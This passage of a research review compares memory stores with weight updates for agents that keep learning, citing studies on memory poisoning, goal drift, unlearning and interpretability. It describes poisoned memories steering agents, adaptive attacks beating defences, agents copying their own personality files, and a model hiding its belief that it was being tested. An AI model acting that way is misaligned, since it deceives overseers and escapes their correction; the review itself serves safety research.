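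*MemPoison* (2026) measured how vulnerable ten agents were to poisoned memories. With ordinary memories, the agents got between 91 and 97 percent of their tasks right. With poisoned memories and no defence, between 55 and 67 percent of their answers moved towards what the attacker wanted. Text that came through tools or other agents did more damage than text typed by a user, so checking only what users type isn't enough.

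Cleaning the memory before use reduced the overall rate of corrupted answers to 27 percent, and the agents still got 93 percent of ordinary tasks right. The rate after cleaning was 8 percent at the first of the test's three difficulty levels and 37 percent at the third.

Another defence is to instruct the agent not to save commands it finds in documents. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports a test of carefully optimised instructions against a basic attack aimed at changing the agent's behaviour. Only 6.2 percent of attempts got into memory with Kimi-K2.6 and 0.4 percent with DeepSeek-v4. When the attack was adapted to the defence, the figures rose to 64.6 and 21.8 percent. A defence that hasn't been tested against adaptive attacks may therefore look much better than it is.

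Detectors that read the model's internal activity did better. With 125 training documents, they had a more than 95 percent chance of rating a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random clean one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But a company that rents its model usually can't see this activity, and even a good detector can raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 90 percent of the poisoned documents but also flags 10 percent of the clean ones. Only about one in 112 flagged documents would be poisoned.

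*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested four tools designed for ordinary prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) and found that they covered memory poisoning only partly. One used a language model with 70 billion weights as a guard and still missed too many attacks. Lin and colleagues found that the security scanner in Hermes, an open-source agent, blocked only one of 40 attacks that went through the agent's own learning process.

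Poisoned text can also end up in weights if a developer trains on it. With a store, the shop at least has a chance of finding the sentence and, if the software recorded where it came from, any other records from the same source.

### Could saved reflection change an agent's goals?

The agents in these experiments changed their behavior, but nothing suggests that their goals changed. Subramani and colleagues argue in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* that memory could eventually change goals too. When a conversation ends, a model without memory loses any conclusions it reached about its values, but an agent with a store can save them and start its next session from there.

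Value systematization is the researcher Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A person might start with ordinary moral intuitions, conclude that they are all really about welfare, and become a utilitarian. Such a change can be an improvement, as when someone extends moral concern to animals, but the same kind of reasoning could also lead to monstrous values.

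An agent might start thinking about its goals because they conflict, as when the shop's agent has to please customers and protect the shop's money. While reasoning about refunds, it might conclude that the shop really wants satisfied customers, and save that as a principle. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them. An agent may also face situations where nobody has clear preferences for it to follow, or it may change its mind about a basic concept such as consciousness and have to work out what that means for its values.

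One objection is that an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. A developer could also try to build agents that don't question their instructions. Subramani and colleagues reply that working out how to do something often involves asking whether an intermediate step is worthwhile, so the habit of questioning goals will exist anyway. It is less obvious that this habit would extend to an agent's highest goals, and they acknowledge that several other researchers disagree.

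*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence about what agents write when they can edit a description of themselves. The study placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Their characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a second copy that it could revise when it had gathered enough important memories.

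Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, of which 27 were about not deceiving themselves. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a separate comparison, the researchers varied how much an agent had to remember before it could reflect. At the lowest threshold, five of the 25 agents changed their profiles within 40 time steps, compared with two at the middle threshold and one at the highest.

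More opportunities to reflect therefore led to more rewriting, at least in these three short runs. But the prompt showed each agent both profiles and asked whether it had changed, which may have suggested that it should have. Ng and colleagues warn that an agent can change its description of itself without changing its values or actions. The few changes they could classify as moral constraints made the profiles kinder, which may just reflect Claude's original training.

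Subramani and colleagues' main reply to their own worry is that people should be able to read both an agent's reasoning and its memories, so a monitor could notice an alarming new principle before the agent acts on it. They also hope that thorough character training would keep reflection from overturning an agent's values. A commenter on their post adds that what an agent chooses to remember may be harder to fake than what it tells people.

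A saved principle such as "satisfied customers come first" doesn't look alarming, so a monitor would need to test what the agent does with it, as with any other note. But the monitor at least has a sentence to test, whereas there might be none to find if the same reflection had changed the weights.

### Goals that spread with the files

Agents that work for the same company will probably share memories, because otherwise each would have to learn the same lessons separately. Several copies of the coding agent Claude Code can already read the same instruction file while working on one task. If one agent saves a bad principle in a shared store, the others can pick it up without any further contact with it.

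Chatbots can already influence each other through people, though more slowly than they could through a shared store, which would need no human go-between. Subramani and colleagues cite a report by Adele Lopez on "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuade users to share prompts that bring out the same character in other conversations.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that the goals most likely to spread are also among the most worrying. An agent that wants lasting influence has a reason to influence later copies, since copies with the same goal would help it, while an agent that only wants to finish its current task has no such reason. Goals of the first kind could therefore become more common in a shared memory, even if they are rare at first. The argument depends on at least one agent acquiring such a goal, and the only evidence of that so far is odd cases such as the spiral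 personas.

Milder influences can spread by accident. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that many agents drift from their instructions under pressure from material in their context, and warns that agents working on a long task can inherit the drift from one another. If the shop's agent hands its tickets to a new agent, the new agent gets the refund habit along with the customer history.

Text files are also far easier to copy than a model. Six months of the shop's records, at 900,000 words, would take up about 5.4 megabytes. The weights of a model with 480 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, take up about 960 gigabytes, roughly 178,000 times as much. Subramani and colleagues discuss a scenario by the writer Egg Syntax in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents with them.

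An adapter can also be small enough to copy easily, but it works only with the model it was trained for, while a text file can be loaded into almost any model. However, the new agent would get only what is in the files, and a different model might refuse to follow them or interpret them differently.

Readable text still has the advantage for ordinary sharing, because someone can see what is spreading, find out which agent wrote it, and remove it from the shared store for every agent at once. The shop could also give each agent its own store, or limit who may write to the shared one.

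### What a rollback brings back

When the shop discovers the refund habit, it can restore the tested agent immediately by emptying the memory store. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused 159 of 160 malware requests without its notes, and removing the notes would return it to that state because the refusals come from the weights, which the notes didn't change.

Rolling back a model can be just as exact if the developer kept the old weights. Lin and colleagues say that a defining feature of agents that train themselves is that their weight changes can't be precisely reversed, but this applies to undoing particular lessons. Rolling back also removes any ability the model gained from the training. The self-training that made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B less safe also raised its score on a set of maths problems from 54.0 to 72.6 percent. Returning to the original weights would restore its safety but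 lose that improvement. Since the harm built up gradually, a version from halfway through the training would probably keep some of the original safety and some of the improvement in maths.

With a store, the shop can undo only part of what its agent learned. If the agent went wrong between rounds 50 and 60, the shop can restore the copy from round 50 and read what the agent saved afterwards. It can then put back a customer's new address and the latest delivery policy, and leave out the refund tickets. The restored agent would again be an untested combination, so the shop would need to repeat its safety tests, but it could do this in an afternoon without training anything.

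Deleting only the ticket that started the habit would be less reliable, because the agent wrote later tickets under its influence. Tallam ran into this problem after restoring an agent's self-description but leaving its memories in place. The restored agent scored 3.6 for how well it matched its own description, compared with 7.0 for the original. Tallam concludes that delay is a risk. The shop has only a handful of records to check after ten rounds, but after six months it has 9,000, any of which the refund habit may have influenced.

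Neither kind of rollback recovers the refunds the shop has already paid, or removes the notes from another agent that has copied them.

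## Can knowledge in the weights be read, corrected or erased?

Rolling back the weights undoes good lessons along with bad ones, so the shop would have to edit the weights directly to change only one customer's code. *Learning to Remember* rates memory inside a model as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion, and as harder to locate when something needs correcting. Researchers have still made a good deal of progress on correcting single facts, some on reading what training has changed, and rather less on erasing knowledge.

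### Rewriting a single fact

Knowledge editing means changing chosen weights so that a model gives a new answer about a particular fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

The researchers began by looking for where a model retrieves a fact. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original internal numbers one word and one layer at a time. Restoring the numbers in some middle layers at the end of the subject's name was often enough to bring the answer back.

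They concluded that certain grids of weights in those layers work like a lookup table. A list of numbers standing for the subject goes in (the key), and a list standing for what the model knows about it comes out (the value). ROME changes one grid so that one key produces a new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

W is the grid before the edit and W′ is the grid after it. The key for the subject is k∗, and v∗ is the value that would make the model give the new answer. The software finds v∗ by trial and adjustment. The difference between the output the editor wants and the grid's current output is v∗ − Wk∗. C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, directs the change towards inputs that other text seldom uses. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a grid of the same shape as W.

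For example, let W be the single row (2, 1) and k∗ the key (1, 1), so the output is 2 + 1 = 3. The target is 8. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means other text uses the first input more heavily than the second. Then C⁻¹k∗ = (0.25, 1), the divisor is 1.25, and Λ = 5 / 1.25 = 4. The change is 4 × (0.25, 1) = (1, 4), so W′ = (3, 5).

| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after |
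|---|---|---|---|
| The one to edit | (1, 1) | 3 | 8 |
| A common one | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| A rare one | (0, 1) | 1 | 5 |

The edited subject now gives exactly the right output, but the outputs for the other two subjects have also changed because they share weights with it. Without C, the change would have been (2.5, 2.5), and the common subject's output would have changed by 2.5 instead of 1. C reduces the side effects on ordinary text and shifts them to rarer subjects.

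ROME needs a subject to serve as the key and a definite new answer, and the customer's code has both. The refund habit can appear with any customer who complains, so it has neither. The shop would have to train it away, as Cursor did with Composer's clarifying questions.

### After a thousand edits

Side effects add up over many edits. If each of a thousand edits moved the common subject's output by 1 in a random direction, the output would typically end up about 32 away from where it began (√1,000 ≈ 32). If every edit moved it in the same direction, it would end up 1,000 away.

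Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested knowledge editing with real changes in the world. They compared snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 questions with answers. They then fed the questions and answers in sequence to five language models with roughly seven or eight billion weights each.

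ROME broke down within the first few hundred updates, as did its successor MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers and can handle many facts at once. A third method, WISE, keeps edited copies of some weights next to the originals. It didn't break the model, but its accuracy fell to the pre-editing level within 10,000 updates.

Thede and colleagues ran a memory store as a baseline. It saved each question with its answer and retrieved the two closest matches whenever the model answered a question. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the original questions, 78.64 percent on rephrased ones, and 66.16 percent on questions written in the voice of a persona such as a pirate or detective. Answers took at most twice as long. The test favored the store, which often contained the exact question being asked. Accuracy on rephrased questions about older facts also fell as newer records competed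 with older ones in the search.

Ordinary training beat the specialised editors too. When the researchers simply kept training an adapter, it learned new facts well for about 100,000 updates, then fell to its starting accuracy or below. When they blended the adapter's new weights with its earlier ones after each batch, it kept improving and forgot little, but it was still far behind the store.

These checks ask whether the right answers changed and the others stayed put. Many agents also have a store, however, and must decide whether to believe a record that contradicts their weights. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured whether editing some facts affects that decision for others. For each of 174 unedited facts, Anand gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a passage and calculated

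M = log P(competing answer) − log P(remembered answer)

where a high M means that the model prefers the competing answer to the one it remembers. Some passages agreed with the model's memory and others contained a true update. The rest made a false claim, either plainly or in the name of some authority. Anand ran the same passages before and after 1,000 edits to other facts.

| Change to the model | General exam score (%) | Spread of preferences after a plain false claim (before = 1) | Correct with retrieved documents (%) |
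|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 1.00 | 59.2 |
| Random noise of similar size | 62.50 | 0.98 | not given |
| Gently trained adapter | 62.75 | 0.64 | 47.1 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 0.62 | 45.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 0.53 | 2.9 |

The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent. The gently trained adapter didn't lower the model's score, but it made the model's preferences more alike from case to case, so the model was worse at telling when to trust a passage. On average, it favored its own answer over the passage more than before, while the MEMIT model favored the passage more. Letting the agent act only when it is confident may not prevent the added errors, because the error rate among the most confident quarter of these decisions rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent.

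General damage to the model doesn't explain this, because random noise that cut the exam score to 37.25 percent spoiled the model's confidence less than MEMIT did, even though MEMIT left the score at 60.5 percent. The figures for retrieved documents come from a stress test that supplied one correct, one outdated and one misleading document with every question, so the effect on an ordinary agent would be smaller. With Mistral-7B, another small model, the adapter's effect varied threefold when only the order of the edits changed.

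With their published settings, three of the five combinations of model and editor gave the new answer to every edited question, but their exam scores fell to the level of guessing. Anand estimated C from fewer text samples than usual for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which could have worsened their results.

If the shop corrected a thousand facts in its agent's weights, it could therefore make the agent worse at using its memory store. The agent might get every corrected fact right but follow an outdated delivery note instead of the current policy.

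### Editors that last longer

Newer editors can handle more edits. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes one, RLEdit, that stayed stable through edits to as many as 15,000 facts on Llama-3-8B, while older editors got steadily worse.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the durable editors share one step. Every edit starts from a key and a gradient, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should move. These editors keep a running mean m and standard deviation σ of those numbers over all edits so far, and rescale each new number z:

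z̃ = (z − m) / σ

If a number has averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 14 is rescaled to 2 because it is two standard deviations above the average. Facts of different kinds then affect the weights on a comparable scale. The editor fits its change to the rescaled numbers with a method that penalises large changes.

Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, later updates end up nearly at right angles to one another, so they hardly disturb each other and their size stays limited. In the experiments, RLEdit and another editor worked through 20,000 edits with the rescaling, but their performance collapsed without it. The editors did better on the second half of the sequence if they had also made the first half, because the running averages were more accurate by then. Ma and colleagues used this finding to design StableEdit, an editor that makes some practice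 edits first.

The proof assumes that all edits come from the same distribution and that the gradients drift more and more slowly. The drift did slow down in the experiments, but an agent's lessons may be less regular, for instance if the shop sells only clothes until June and then adds furniture. Anand's test didn't include any of these newer editors, so it doesn't show whether they have the same hidden effect on how a model treats documents.

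*EngramEdit* (2026) instead avoids the most widely shared weights by changing the model's conditional memory, which holds learned vectors that particular inputs activate. It penalises large changes to vectors that unrelated inputs are likely to use, much as ROME does with C. After 5,000 edits in batches of 100, the model still gave the new answers in different wordings and kept most of its unrelated knowledge.

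So only the older methods break down after a few hundred edits. A company may now be able to correct a few thousand plain facts in the weights, though it should test much more than the corrected answers.

### What follows from a corrected fact

When a customer moves from Lyon to Oslo, her country also changes, from France to Norway. Thede and colleagues tested such implications with two-step questions. For example, a model that has learned that podcasts are named after the iPod, and that Apple makes the iPod, should be able to say which company makes the device podcasts are named after.

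None of the methods, including the store, helped much here. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so the search found both facts for only 10 percent of questions. Even when given both facts, the models usually did no better than with the first alone. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and they had to answer immediately. A current agent can search for the first fact, read it and then search for the second. A model with edited weights could also write out the two steps, if both edits still work when it recalls the facts in its own words.

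Training can also teach the connections directly. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduces each new fact in a story that gives its background, then trains the model on questions that take several steps to answer. Stories worked better than bare facts with every dataset and method in the comparison. Accuracy held up over five successive batches, and the MMLU score didn't fall. Five batches are few for an agent that learns every day, but the result suggests that models reason poorly from new facts partly because of how editors present them.

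### Erasing something, and the model to compare with

Unlearning means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. For weights there is a direct way to pass the removal test, which is to train again without the item. Xu and colleagues write the training data as D, the part to forget as D_f and the rest as D_r. A training procedure A turns data into weights:

θ_old = A(D)

θ_clean = A(D_r)

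Training involves chance, so repeated runs give slightly different weights. Unlearning is exact if the weights it produces have the same probability distribution as those from retraining on D_r. It is much weaker evidence if the unlearned and retrained models give the same answers to a list of test questions.

Retraining a whole model is expensive. According to Meta's documentation, training the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 took 1.3 million hours of processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, retraining for each deletion would cost $2.6 million, although a company could collect requests and retrain once for all of them.

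The shop doesn't need to repeat the original training to remove something an agent learned after release, because the original training data never contained the customer's code. It can return to the tested weights and repeat only its own training, without her tickets. That may take minutes if the shop trains one small adapter on a few thousand tickets, but it has to keep all the other tickets to do this.

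Retraining without one user's data is harder when an agent updates itself in many rounds. At five hours a round, a system like Composer goes through about 870 rounds in six months. Removing a user whose data was used in the first round would mean redoing all of them. The data from later rounds would still carry that user's influence, because other users produced it while interacting with versions trained on the removed data.

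Most methods therefore start from the trained model and adjust it. Training minimises a sum such as

J(θ) = λ_f L_f(θ) + λ_r L_r(θ) + γ Ω(θ, θ_old)

L_f is low when the model has lost what it should forget, and L_r is low when it still does well on the data it should keep. Ω grows as the weights move away from the old ones. λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts. In the simplest version, L_f is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so each training step makes the answer to be forgotten less likely.

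Unlearning can raise the loss on a fact too much. Suppose the model gives 4417 with a probability of 0.9, which is a loss of about 0.1. A model that was never trained on the code would give it a probability of one in 10,000, a loss of about 9.2. If unlearning pushes the loss far beyond 9.2, 4417 becomes less likely than any other code, which shows that the model was once trained on it.

Someone also has to decide what belongs in D_f. The code might come from one ticket, but a general fact may come from many documents that nobody can list.

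*TOFU* (2024), a test by Maini, Feng and colleagues, makes it practical to compare unlearning with retraining. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions with answers about each, and trained a model on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method must then remove 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors from the model. Because the invented authors appear in no other training data, the researchers could train another copy of the original model on the remaining authors alone and test statistically whether the two models' answers differ. None of the methods they tried unlearned effectively.

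### Does erased knowledge come back?

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still hold the information. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression, as distinct from removal. Researchers tell the two apart by changing the test conditions.

In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made small, harmless changes to the questions in popular unlearning tests. They found that some supposedly forgotten information was still available, and that some models had lost more of their other knowledge than the original tests showed. The tests were particularly unreliable when a question connected something the model should forget with something it should keep.

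In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether further training could bring back unlearned facts. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and asked about the others, which couldn't be inferred from the first group. The model could regain 88 percent of the accuracy it had before unlearning, which shouldn't have happened if the information had gone.

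That result matters for an agent that keeps learning, because every update trains it further. After forgetting 4417, the shop's agent would keep handling other customers' codes, which is loosely similar to Deeb and Roger's test. However, the 88 percent applies to facts from a model's original training. Deeb and Roger also found signs that knowledge from a short later round of training is easier to remove, and an agent would learn its own lessons in such a round.

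Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it costs less to run, but this can undo unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that also protect a model's other abilities. Before rounding, the models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After strong rounding, they retained 83 percent. These methods change each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.512 to 0.508, both values round to 0.5.

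A more robust method takes nearly as much computing as training a new model from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a fresh model to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. The fresh model learns the unlearned model's behavior, but not the knowledge that model still holds and no longer shows. In a variant that needs less computing, they partly scrambled a copy of the unlearned model's weights and trained that copy in place of the fresh model. At its strongest setting, the variant resisted retraining as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data, and used 60 to 80 percent of the computing needed to train such a model. The tests behind that comparison used synthetic language and arithmetic tasks.

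Xu and colleagues set a demanding standard for claiming that information has been removed. Little of the target information may remain, the model must keep its other abilities, and its unrelated behaviour must change very little. These conditions must hold for every route by which the information could reappear, under every kind of attack the evaluators consider, and at every later time they check, including after new updates. The review covers work up to August 2026 and concludes that tests of models alone can't yet establish that information stays removed after later updates and is also gone from the stores around a model.

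### Reading what an update changed

To audit an update directly, the shop would have to interpret 65,536 unlabeled numbers for one small adapter on one grid. Researchers instead compare the model before and after training, which is called model diffing.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both versions of a model the same random text. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it reads. The researchers recorded them for the first few tokens and averaged the difference:

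δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

δ carried information about the training even though the text was unrelated to it. Adding δ to the model's activations as it wrote made it produce text that resembled the training data in format and general content. An auditing agent with access to these results was much better at identifying the subject of the training than agents that could only question the model. The experiments covered models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including models that had learned false facts or harmful behaviour.

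An adapter trained only on refund tickets might show traces of its training in this way. But Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, where a model learns narrow material too closely. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed them. Developers have a good reason to mix their data anyway, because it protects what a model has already learned, so this method may reveal less about the shop's agent if it is trained well.

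Another approach trains a model to describe its own changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call it diff interpretation tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made many small weight updates with known effects, such as a hidden behaviour, and paired each with a description. They then trained a separate adapter that makes an updated model describe what changed. It worked in two trial settings, one where the model had to report hidden behaviours and one where it had to summarise new knowledge.

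The shop could ask such a model to describe what it had learned from the shop's tickets, and the answer might mention refunds. But the model learned to give these descriptions by practicing on updates the researchers had invented, so the shop would need examples of updates like its own to trust the answer. It could check the descriptions by planting a habit and seeing whether the model mentions it, as it would with a model that reads a text store.

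### Translating a model's internal activity into text

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a more general translator. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns a set of activations h into a written description. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations:

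h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the description has to carry information about h. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. A description could mention, for example, a user's occupation that the model had inferred from the conversation.

They used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was taking a test but didn't write this down. On a benchmark in which agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents given the translations did better than those without them, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

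The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. A description could contain a false detail, or its wording could serve as a private code between the two copies. The researchers therefore checked their findings by other means, such as changing the prompt.

A translation shows what the model computes about one particular input, so the shop's auditor may see the refund habit only after supplying a complaint that triggers it. Someone auditing a text file can come across the line about refunds without looking for it. None of these methods for reading weights identifies which tickets taught the habit, so an audit of the weights could not trace it to its source unless the shop had kept its own record of the training data.

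Anthropic is nevertheless relying more on such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Monitors based on such translation already run in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

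The need to read what is inside a model is growing because models write down less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This also affects agents with readable memory, since their notes don't show how the model interprets them.

### Do the safety mechanisms survive an update?

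An auditor doesn't have to understand an entire update to ask whether it has damaged the model's safety training. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez argues that today's safety evaluations are inadequate for a model that changes itself after it is tested, and proposes checking whether its safety training is still intact.

Researchers would first identify the internal features, perhaps 50 of them, that make the version evaluators tested refuse harmful requests. After each batch of updates, software would check whether those features still respond to harmful requests and still lead to refusals. Barez calls this differential interpretability.

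Checking 50 features would take far less work than trying thousands of prompts, so a developer could do it after every batch instead of at occasional checkpoints. It might also give an early warning, because a mechanism could weaken for some time before the model visibly stops refusing. Barez says the tools don't exist yet. Most current methods describe a model whose weights aren't changing.

A short list of features may not be enough. Anand found that the harm from MEMIT's edits was distributed across five layers. When only one layer was changed, the spread of the model's preferences stayed between 0.97 and 1.03 times its original value, but when all five were changed, it fell to 0.62 times. An inspector who tested each layer's change separately would have approved every one. Anand measured how a model judges documents, so refusals could behave differently, but the result is a reason not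 to assume that safety damage will be in one place.

If further learning changed what the model counts as harm, as Knoche fears, the refusal mechanism would still be intact, but harmful requests would no longer trigger it. The check would also have to cover the concepts that lead to a refusal, and researchers can't yet list those completely.

Using the check to select updates would make it less reliable over time. If a developer discarded every update that disturbed the 50 features, some of the remaining updates would make the model less safe without disturbing those features. Ordinary safety tests have the same weakness, but the two kinds of check might miss different problems.

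Shao and colleagues' self-training experiments would suit a first trial of this check, because the researchers tested their models every ten steps while safety declined. If the refusal features weakened well before the model began refusing less often, a developer could stop training in time. If both declined together, the check would mainly save money on testing.

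## Which kinds of learning need weight updates?

Weight updates are harder to read, correct and erase than text, so a developer would want a good reason to make them. The usual reason is that an agent might never get good at some things by keeping notes alone, just as someone can read every book about swimming and still be unable to swim.

### Stored answers and new combinations

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) gives the most precise version of this argument, a theorem about knowledge that comes in combinations. Suppose the shop sells 100 kinds of product and its agent must know how to pack any two of them in one box, which makes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If the memory store holds the answer for a pair, the agent gets it right. For any other pair, the frozen model has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves, and it succeeds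 at most a fraction ᾱ of the time.

With n of the N pairs in the store, the agent's accuracy over all pairs is at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) ᾱ

Let δ be the share of errors the shop will accept and k the number of concepts, here products. To reach an accuracy of 1 − δ, the store needs at least

n = ((1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ)) · k(k − 1)/2

examples. For 100 products and a target of 90 percent, this gives:

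| Accuracy on unseen pairs (ᾱ) | Examples the store needs |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3,713 |
| 0.85 | 1,650 |
| 0.9 or more | No minimum |

The number of examples the store needs grows with the square of the number of products. With 1,000 products and ᾱ at 0.6, the store would need about 375,000.

If the packing follows a rule, a model that trains its weights may need far fewer. By a standard result in learning theory, a suitable learner reaches the same accuracy with probability 1 − β after a number of examples that is at most a constant multiple of

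(d log(1/δ) + log(1/β)) / δ

Here d measures how complicated the possible rules are, and the number of products doesn't appear. Xu, Dai and Zhang give an example from arithmetic, in which the answer for two numbers is the remainder when their product plus a secret constant c is divided by a prime. With 101 as the prime, if 12 and 9 give 14, then c must be 7, since 108 + 7 = 115, which leaves a remainder of 14. That one example is enough to work out the answer for every other pair.

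In the same example, an agent that can run a short program could also work out c from one stored pair, write "c = 7" in its notes and get every later pair right. Its ᾱ would then be 1, and the theorem would set no minimum. Xu, Dai and Zhang accept that their bound no longer applies once the frozen model reaches the target by any combination of retrieval, prompting and working out the rule itself. Someone therefore has to measure ᾱ in each case.

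When there is no rule to learn, training has no advantage either. An agent can't work out the next customer's code from a hundred others, so it has to hold every code separately, whether in a memory store or in its weights.

The theorem therefore matters only for rules that a model can absorb through training but can't work out from examples in its context. Better models shrink that category. Raising ᾱ from 0.6 to 0.85 cuts the number of examples required by more than half, and raising it to 0.9 removes the requirement. The theorem also assumes a learner suited to the rule, which ordinary language-model training may not be. Xu, Dai and Zhang did not compare the two approaches with equal computing power on a frontier model (one of the most capable available). They say their claim about performance would be false in any field where a frozen agent with notes keeps matching one that updates its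 weights.

They suggest testing whether an agent that meets concepts one at a time over many sessions can then combine them, both with its notes and without. Without its notes, an agent that has only kept notes can do no better than on its first day, because its weights haven't changed. That matters to the shop only if the notes might be lost or the search might fail to find them.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

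*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight ways of learning on one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off. Two of the methods rewrite a prompt. GEPA evolves the agent's instructions, and ACE edits a list of lessons. Four others train the weights. SFT imitates correct answers, SDFT does so while keeping the model close to its previous version, and GRPO and SDPO learn from the model's own attempts. Cartridges compresses text into numerical codes, and In-place TTT compresses it into temporary weight changes.

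| What changed | Rewriting a prompt | Training the weights | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | GEPA gained almost 40 percent on finance, then lost nearly all of it | SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three | Flat or falling |
| Facts in Wikipedia over three months | GEPA scored highest on changed facts (up to 0.24), but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on unchanged ones | GRPO gained a little; SDFT fell from 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts | Little change |
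| Share prices after annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | Did badly on future years | SDFT reached about 62 percent on future years; GRPO got worse | Cartridges stayed at 55 to 58 percent |
| An email account the agent itself alters, in three-step tasks | ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4 to 46.5 percent | SFT raised the 8-billion-weight model from 0 to 40.0 percent | Not tested |

The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings. However, GEPA carries a single prompt from one subject to the next, so edits for biology could overwrite the prompt's advice about finance. A memory store could keep the two in separate files and load whichever one fits the question. None of the eight methods did this, so GEPA's forgetting is evidence against relying on one evolving prompt, but not strong evidence for or against memory stores.

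The results on changed facts also depended on untidy data, because many of the Wikipedia edits only altered formatting. When the researchers kept only the genuine changes and gave credit for partly correct answers, learning new facts no longer lowered scores on old ones. But most methods hardly learned the new facts. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on the last batch, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. A searchable store is much better for adding new facts, since the one Thede and colleagues tested was nearly perfect on its original questions.

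The other two rows are weak evidence at best. Each year of annual reports had only 50 test cases, so each year's score has a standard error of about seven points. In the email tasks, the two methods used different models. The smaller model also learned from a stronger agent's successful runs, while ACE drew its lessons from its own agent's runs.

### Notes and training on the same tasks

An agent that works for one employer does many related tasks in the same environment. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation with 109 tasks from four environments: one code repository, one set of apps, one simulated laboratory and one database. They scored Qwen3.5-9B on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

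Without learning, the agent succeeded 28.8 percent of the time. Putting records of its earlier attempts in the context window raised this to 49.4 percent, a gain of 20.6 percentage points. When the researchers also trained an adapter by reinforcement learning, the success rate rose to 51.6 percent, a further gain of 2.2 points.

With the records, the agent spent less time looking things up, but it often skipped inspecting or checking the current task. This fits the finding that stores of completed tasks make agents readier to act. Training restored some of that checking, which suggests that a weight update can sometimes correct a fault that memory introduces. There may also have been too few tasks to train on, since each environment supplied only 21 to 44.

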